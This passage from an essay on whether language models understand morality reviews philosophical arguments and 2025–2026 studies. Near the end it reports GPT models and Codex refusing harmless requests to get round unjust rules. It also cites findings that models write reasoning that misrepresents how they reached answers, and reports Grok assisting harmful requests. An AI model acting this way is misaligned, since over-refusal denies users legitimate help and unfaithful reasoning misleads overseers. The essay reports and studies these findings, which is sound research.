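This may be true of some systems, but it doesn't follow from the way they learned, because what someone responds to now can differ from what led her to acquire the disposition. Parents probably care about their children partly because caring helped their ancestors pass on their genes, but a mother who gets up to comfort a crying baby isn't thinking about her genes. Similarly, a system might have learned to avoid cruelty because people rated cruel answers badly, but now respond to the cruelty itself. A good test would be what it does when it expects people to prefer the cruel answer.

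Semler concludes that existing systems lack moral understanding on both Hills's account and Sliwa's, partly because they have no mental states. Semler's evidence about their performance comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 models, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives a much more optimistic assessment of newer ones.

MedEthEx, an older program that Semler discusses, did more than look up answers. An expert in medical ethics gave it a set of cases, with the right action for each and an estimate of how strongly three duties applied: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. From these it worked out a principle that it could apply to other cases. But someone still had to enter the information about the duties in the right form. MedEthEx couldn't have noticed that a patient was frightened, and it couldn't have taken the fear into account unless the fear affected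 one of the three duties.

### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a system needs feelings to have moral understanding. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect vulnerable people but never feel guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, and that neither can be a moral agent because neither can feel pleasure or pain.

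Véliz thinks nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. A robot might offer to carry a person's heavy shopping, but her aching arms would only be part of an instruction, not a reason for the robot to help. Its values would be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for how much each one mattered. Véliz doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has felt other pains.

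Semler replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of Hills's six abilities requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning experiences that feel like something. A system without it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain affects how people act. Semler thinks this would be enough for the system to know what it ought to do and how to do it. People often feel the pull of a moral reason, but Semler argues that this feeling is common rather than necessary, since people also make some moral decisions without feeling anything.

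The question about fish supports Semler to some extent. Nobody knows what it is like for a salmon to suffocate, so biologists study its nerves and behaviour, and a system that felt nothing could study these too. Véliz could answer that the biologists have at least been in pain, so they know what sort of thing they are looking for. That reply is more persuasive about why pain is bad than about which animals feel it. A system that had never felt anything might work out everything that follows from pain being bad, but accept that pain is bad only in the way the pupil accepts his teacher's proof.

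*The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* gives experience an even larger role. It proposes that Huckleberry Finn appreciates his reasons for helping Jim because he experiences them as directing him to help, and it rejects explanations that appeal only to the functions of his mental states. On this view, a zombie Huck, who has no experiences, would not appreciate those reasons even if he did exactly the same things for Jim. If this is right, no system without experiences could appreciate a moral reason, however well it used one. Semler disagrees, and thinks such a system acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right.

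Véliz also considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. One of Véliz's replies is that algorithms follow instructions, and instructions are only rough substitutes for moral reasons. An algorithm told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but there would always be cases they hadn't thought of. This is a problem for many real systems, but not for the machine with the stored answers, because its programmers thought of every case.

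Véliz is more worried that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame for the resulting harm. This is a good reason to keep holding people responsible, but it doesn't show that a machine can't understand why something is wrong.

### Other ways to produce understanding

Block's machine is a better objection to the idea that acting like a moral agent is enough, since it talks like Mary but none of its replies are its own. Functionalists about the mind can agree, because they define mental states by their causal roles and not just by the resulting behaviour. For example, the belief that salmon suffer is a state that normally comes from evidence about salmon, combines with other beliefs and affects what a person decides to eat. Block's machine has no state with this role, though a different machine might.

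In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines future systems of this kind. They have no experiences, but they reason reliably about moral questions and act "from morality, rather than merely in accordance with morality".

Block himself has doubts about functionalism. He describes a computer that calculates how every particle in a person's body would move and uses the result to behave exactly as she would. He thinks that when she would be doing philosophy, the computer is only calculating the paths of particles. That claim is much less obvious than his verdict on the stored list. The calculation would have to track everything that happens in her brain while she thinks about fish, whereas nothing in the list corresponds to thinking.

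Sliwa's account also seems to leave room for machines, because it lets people acquire moral knowledge through different mechanisms. A machine without emotions might compensate by reasoning very well. In a thesis, Semler says the account treats moral understanding as "multiply realizable", but doubts that Sliwa would extend it to something that couldn't reason about morality at all.

Sliwa can also explain what is wrong with the stored list. If a user tells the machine that salmon feel pain, it gives a suitable reply but acquires no knowledge, because the list doesn't change. A child told the same thing may start to wonder whether trout feel pain too.

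### What it means to grasp morality "in concept"

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that language models already have a kind of grasp of morality. They think a concept consists of its connections with other things. The concept of fairness, for example, consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness, such as impartiality. A child learns it by gradually connecting the word with effort, reward and what people deserve. A language model also forms connections, because training repeatedly adjusts it to predict the next piece of text better.

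They think moral values are products of a society's history and that people express them mainly in language. A model that has learned from enough text should therefore have picked up the structure of these values, including the disagreements about them, even before developers train it to favour particular values. They think this later training removes some of what the model has learned.

This may well be a real achievement, but it isn't the grasp Hills or Dishaw has in mind. An anthropologist could learn everything a fishing village thinks about killing fish, including both sides of every local argument, without forming a view on whether it is wrong. Understanding why something is wrong also requires getting the reasons right, and Pock and colleagues themselves describe the society that models learn from as unfair and unjust. They accept that models don't have intentions and can't settle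 on one context or point of view as people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a similar lack of a stable moral standpoint as a reason to doubt models' moral competence.

Pock and colleagues add that meaning is shown by taking part in conversation, and that modern language models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. But Block's machine would pass it too, so their argument would be stronger if it relied on what models have learned rather than on how well they converse.

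Language models don't look up whole conversations in a list. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they represent different moral concepts in an organised way, so Block's argument doesn't apply to them directly. But Block also describes a more practical machine, which combines a much shorter list with tricks from a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. That program picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions about them.

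A real system could likewise combine some reasoning with a lot of remembered text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. People have long argued in print about the ethics of eating fish, so a good answer about that is much weaker evidence of understanding than a good answer about a kind of farm nobody has described.

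## Language models tested on moral reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that current tests can show good moral performance but not moral competence. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the university news service UAB Reporter (2026) that competence requires a model to base its answers on the morally relevant considerations.

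May doesn't dispute that models can perform well. He cites studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI system's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. But he thinks it is too soon to call this moral expertise, because nobody has tests for the capacity the word implies. He believes current systems lack moral competence, though future ones might have it.

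Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. One is the facsimile problem, which requires researchers to use questions that no model has seen before. Researchers also need to ask the same thing in different ways, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in open-ended and multiple-choice form.

Another obstacle is that a consideration can matter in one setting and not in another. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects his surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore suggest writing scenarios with details that researchers can swap, some relevant and some not, to see which swaps change a model's answer. The last obstacle is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so a single set of correct answers is not enough.

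Block's machine would pass the swapping test because it has every answer stored, which is impossible for a real model. If a real model responds correctly to many new swaps, that is good evidence that the details themselves affect its answers. Some people would require more than this for competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that current models have no moral competence if the term covers only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

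### Marking answers against a philosopher's list

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning because a moral dilemma may have several defensible answers. In about three-fifths of its 1,000 dilemmas, the model advises someone, such as a person wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked with care. In the rest, an AI system has to decide for itself. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

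Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, about 23 per dilemma. The largest group of criteria, 39 per cent, concerns identifying what matters, and another 24 per cent concerns how the considerations fit together. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something critically important. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer scores 100 if it meets all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones.

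Models fell well short of that. In a later analysis, 13 models scored between 63 and 75 on the original criteria. *MoReBench* also found that a model's size and its results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it reasoned about morality.

It is hard to know how bad a score of 70 is, and it shouldn't be read like an exam mark, because the benchmark doesn't report how philosophers would do under the same conditions. The closest comparison comes from a check of the criteria, for which Chiu and colleagues had experts write analyses of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. The best ones averaged 0.53 for one conclusion and 0.55 for the opposite one. The paper's scoring formula runs from −1 to 1. If the figures use that scale, 0.53 corresponds to about 76 out of 100, slightly better than the best model. If they are fractions of the maximum, the experts did worse than all 13 models.

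The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can explain what matters in a case and how it matters. Even in the dilemmas where an AI system has to decide for itself, the model being tested only writes an analysis, so its answers don't show what it would do.

### Asking models to write the list

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argue that the benchmark made models look worse than they are. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should cover, while the models had to write one. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the model's.

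| Model | Share of the philosopher's list that the model's list covered (%) | Score for an ordinary written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Someone who asks about a friend's unappealing meal wants a few sensible points that lead to a conclusion, not 23 considerations. An answer can leave out minor considerations that a list would have room for. Zhu and Lazar's measure also rewards coverage, so a model loses little by including extra points.

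The wording of the criteria accounts for more of the lost points. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 published criteria against the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. It flagged 44 per cent as breaking the rule, often because they combined several demands. After GPT-5.4 and a second model rewrote these criteria, the average score for the original answers rose from 71 to 89.

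This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but some of the original criteria were hard to meet because they reasonably required an answer to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Samir could have listed honesty and his friend's feelings before he asked anyone for advice, but he didn't know which mattered more. If the rewriting removed this requirement, the higher scores show that models mention the right considerations, but are weaker evidence that they know how those considerations affect the decision.

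The results for small models in the table raise a similar doubt. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is tiny by current standards, produced lists nearly as complete as those of the leading models, though its written answers scored far lower. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. Another possible explanation is that many items on these lists, such as the effects on everyone involved, apply to almost any dilemma.

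Models also listed points that the philosophers missed. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, 11 models produced 5,748 points that appeared only in their lists, compared with 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The philosophers more often added consequences specific to the case, such as damage to a career or relationship.

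The two methods therefore measure different things. Writing a list shows how much a model knows about what can matter, which is closest to what Sliwa requires for understanding. Writing an answer also requires the model to select and weigh those considerations. Zhu and Lazar make a similar distinction, and say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

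### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Nobody at the picnic pointed out to Emma that Miss Bates's poverty mattered, but test scenarios usually highlight the morally relevant features. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used such scenarios. A writer can highlight these features by leaving out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, or by using loaded words such as "steal".

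*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested models without this help. In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 scenarios from earlier publications. They picked out the relevant features, weighed them, explained why each one mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and several did better. The results imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's choice of relevant features to a human's about 58 per cent of the time.

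The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios with little loaded language and plenty of irrelevant detail. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and would be expected to win about 41 per cent of comparisons with a human answer. The models still did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and reaching a conclusion. They resembled the woman who can explain what is wrong with exploitation once a friend has told her the internship is exploitative.

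The experiment was small, however, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which may mean the assessors couldn't always recognise the better analysis.

Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* reports a larger follow-up with different results. His group asked models to list the relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript. A very small model failed completely when distractions were added, but capable models produced much the same lists either way. Lazar says picking out moral features from text now seems basically solved, though he allows that the test may be too easy. His group has also started testing models on video, where most of what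 the camera records is irrelevant, but it has no definitive results yet.

A model that names the right features may still not rely on them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Lazar's group took some of its distractions from that work. The two groups may have tested different models, but their results are compatible, since a distraction could change a model's verdict without changing the features it lists as relevant. If that happens, we can't trust the model to draw the right conclusion in a new case, even if it can explain what matters.

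### The same verdict for different reasons

Tara gives good advice but explains it by the deity's will. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for something similar in language models. They gave 500 short items from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, to seven models and five human annotators, with three annotators judging each item. On 300 items, the people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

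Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88 or 89 per cent of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The models' reasons differed more from the annotators' reasons. In one item, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has nothing to do with how one pays a toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

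The models' answer in the toll booth case was part of a pattern. On items about excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. The models also cited promises much less often than people did, and harm, respect and justice more often. In the toll booth case, they seem to have picked the worst thing in the story instead of the fact that answers the question. On Hills's list, this is a failure to give the right explanation of a correct verdict.

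But the annotators often disagreed about reasons too. Machidon and colleagues measured how far two sets of chosen principles overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On the items about excuses, the average was 0.27 between two annotators and 0.24 between an annotator and a model. On everyday wrongs, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. The annotators all came from a broadly Central European background, so other people might have chosen differently. The form also allowed only one main reason, although the car thief's excuse is both irrelevant and an admission of wrongdoing. The models' explanations differ systematically from people's, but by less than the toll booth example suggests.

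### Whether the stated reasons produce the answer

A model could give an excellent explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, by Aryan Kasat and colleagues, looks for signs of this by comparing the reasons models give with the choices they make. Thirteen models gave more than 600 responses to six well-known dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models scored the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

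The scorers placed 86 per cent of the responses in the top two stages. According to the paper, only about 20 per cent of people are in those stages. In most models, the reasons and the choices broadly matched. But GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often appealed to high principles while making choices that the scorers associated with winning approval or following rules. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason at length. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models show "moral ventriloquism", meaning that they have learned the language of mature moral thought without the development that normally underlies it.

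The evidence for this is weaker than the name suggests. Kohlberg scored people's reasons instead of their verdicts, because someone at any stage might say that Heinz should steal the drug, or that he shouldn't, so it is unclear what makes a choice "low-stage". Kasat and colleagues also infer that models don't adapt their reasoning to the problem, because each model scored at much the same stage on every dilemma, but two very different arguments can belong to the same stage. The models also made their choices only as part of a written answer, so the study is much better evidence about whether their conclusions fit their explanations than about how they act.

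There is more direct evidence that a model's account of its own reasoning can mislead. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent what caused a model's answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. This matters for *MoReBench* because it mainly scores the reasoning that models write before they answer, and for some commercial models it has only a summary of that reasoning.

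Researchers can also look inside a model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found organised representations of moral concepts. Sebastian Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon (2025) disabled parts of a network and identified groups of neurons specialised for different kinds of moral concern. These studies suggest that models have learned more than a stock of moral phrases, but they don't show that a model's stated reason is the one that produced its verdict.

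Researchers could test this with the question about fish by weakening a model's internal representation of the salmon's suffering and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then stopped condemning the meal, the suffering probably contributed to its original verdict. If it condemned the meal as firmly as before and still cited the suffering, the stated reason would appear to have had no effect on the verdict. Kasat and colleagues accept that no one can be certain of their hypothesis without evidence from inside models.

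### Knowing the reasons and acting on them

Lazar distinguishes two kinds of competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Behavioural competence is being disposed to take those actions. He points out that either can exist without the other, since someone may know what is right but be disinclined to do it, or be very bad at analysis but do the right thing by instinct.

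The weak-willed fund manager has analytical competence without the behavioural kind, because he concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and then raises it. Julie is closer to having behavioural competence without the analytical kind, at least if analysis means putting reasons into words. The other fund manager lacks both. He can explain why his plan is wrong, but he doesn't know that its wrongness is a reason to stop. Asking him only to explain the wrongness wouldn't reveal this, so a good test of analytical competence must also ask what he should do.

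Lazar is increasingly confident that models have analytical competence when they reason about one case at a time, and he suspects nothing fundamental prevents them from acquiring the rest. He says his group has mostly studied analytical competence. The newest models named in the papers above come from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since, so some of the weaknesses may already be gone. But better analysis would not by itself show that a model acts on its reasons.

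One of his group's experiments comes closer to testing action. Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar asked models for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would do no harm. They also included requests that a model should clearly refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart.

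This experiment bears on whether models treat considerations as reasons, because refusing is an action, not just a statement about a case. A model that refuses whether or not a rule deserves respect isn't responding to what makes rules worth following, though it might still be able to explain why the rule is unjust. Lazar thinks the problem comes from how developers train the models, not from a limit on their abilities.

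With Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, Lazar also tested whether models give considerations a steady weight. The researchers wrote 100 series of seven statements, each statement describing more of something that matters than the one before. In an invented example, a series runs from rescuing one person to rescuing seven. Models ranked the statements in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then made them choose between each statement and an unrelated one, such as protecting a forest. A model that gives rescue a steady weight should choose it more often as the number of people rises. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a model without the usual later training scored 10 per cent.

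So the models knew that rescuing seven people is better than rescuing six, but they didn't always use this when something else was at stake. Anna would have the same trouble if a friend told her that honesty mattered more than her parents' worry and she then had to decide about a shorter trip. The experiment tests how models judge new cases and gives little evidence about how they act. Lazar doesn't expect these forced choices to predict what models would do in practice.

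### Teaching models the reasons behind principles

Developers can train a model to follow rules, or they can try to teach it why the rules are there. Lazar thinks Anthropic has taken the second approach further than OpenAI. Anthropic's early method, constitutional AI, had models use a short set of written principles to improve their own answers. The company has since replaced those principles with a much longer document about Claude's character and values. When Lazar asked Claude for help finding people who wanted to get round unjust rules, it was reluctant but explained why, and his answers to its concerns reassured it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, simply refused. Lazar suspects that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, taught them to defer too readily to authority.

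In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, and says it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. This is close to what Hills would recommend, since someone who knows only a rule has no guidance in cases the rule doesn't cover.

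*Governing AI through character* is more critical of Anthropic's public texts. It argues that turning people's varied and conflicting moral views into a principle or a score also settles which kinds of disagreement count. Claude may disagree open-mindedly or refuse a harmful request, but other kinds of disagreement are treated as misalignment. Anthropic has often made the important judgements before Claude makes any. A company has good reason to limit what its models do on their own judgement, but these limits make understanding harder to detect, because a model that defers may have failed to see a reason, or may have seen it and learned not to act on it.

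Giving a model reasons also doesn't guarantee that it will grasp them. Mary gave Eleanor a reason, and Eleanor could repeat it but couldn't apply it to fish. A model that learns a developer's explanations might likewise just get better at reciting them. Researchers could test for this with cases in which following a principle would defeat its purpose. Suppose a model has learned to keep medical records private because disclosure can harm patients, and an unconscious patient will die unless a doctor learns about her allergy. If the model has grasped the reason, it should tell the doctor about the allergy and keep the rest of her record private.
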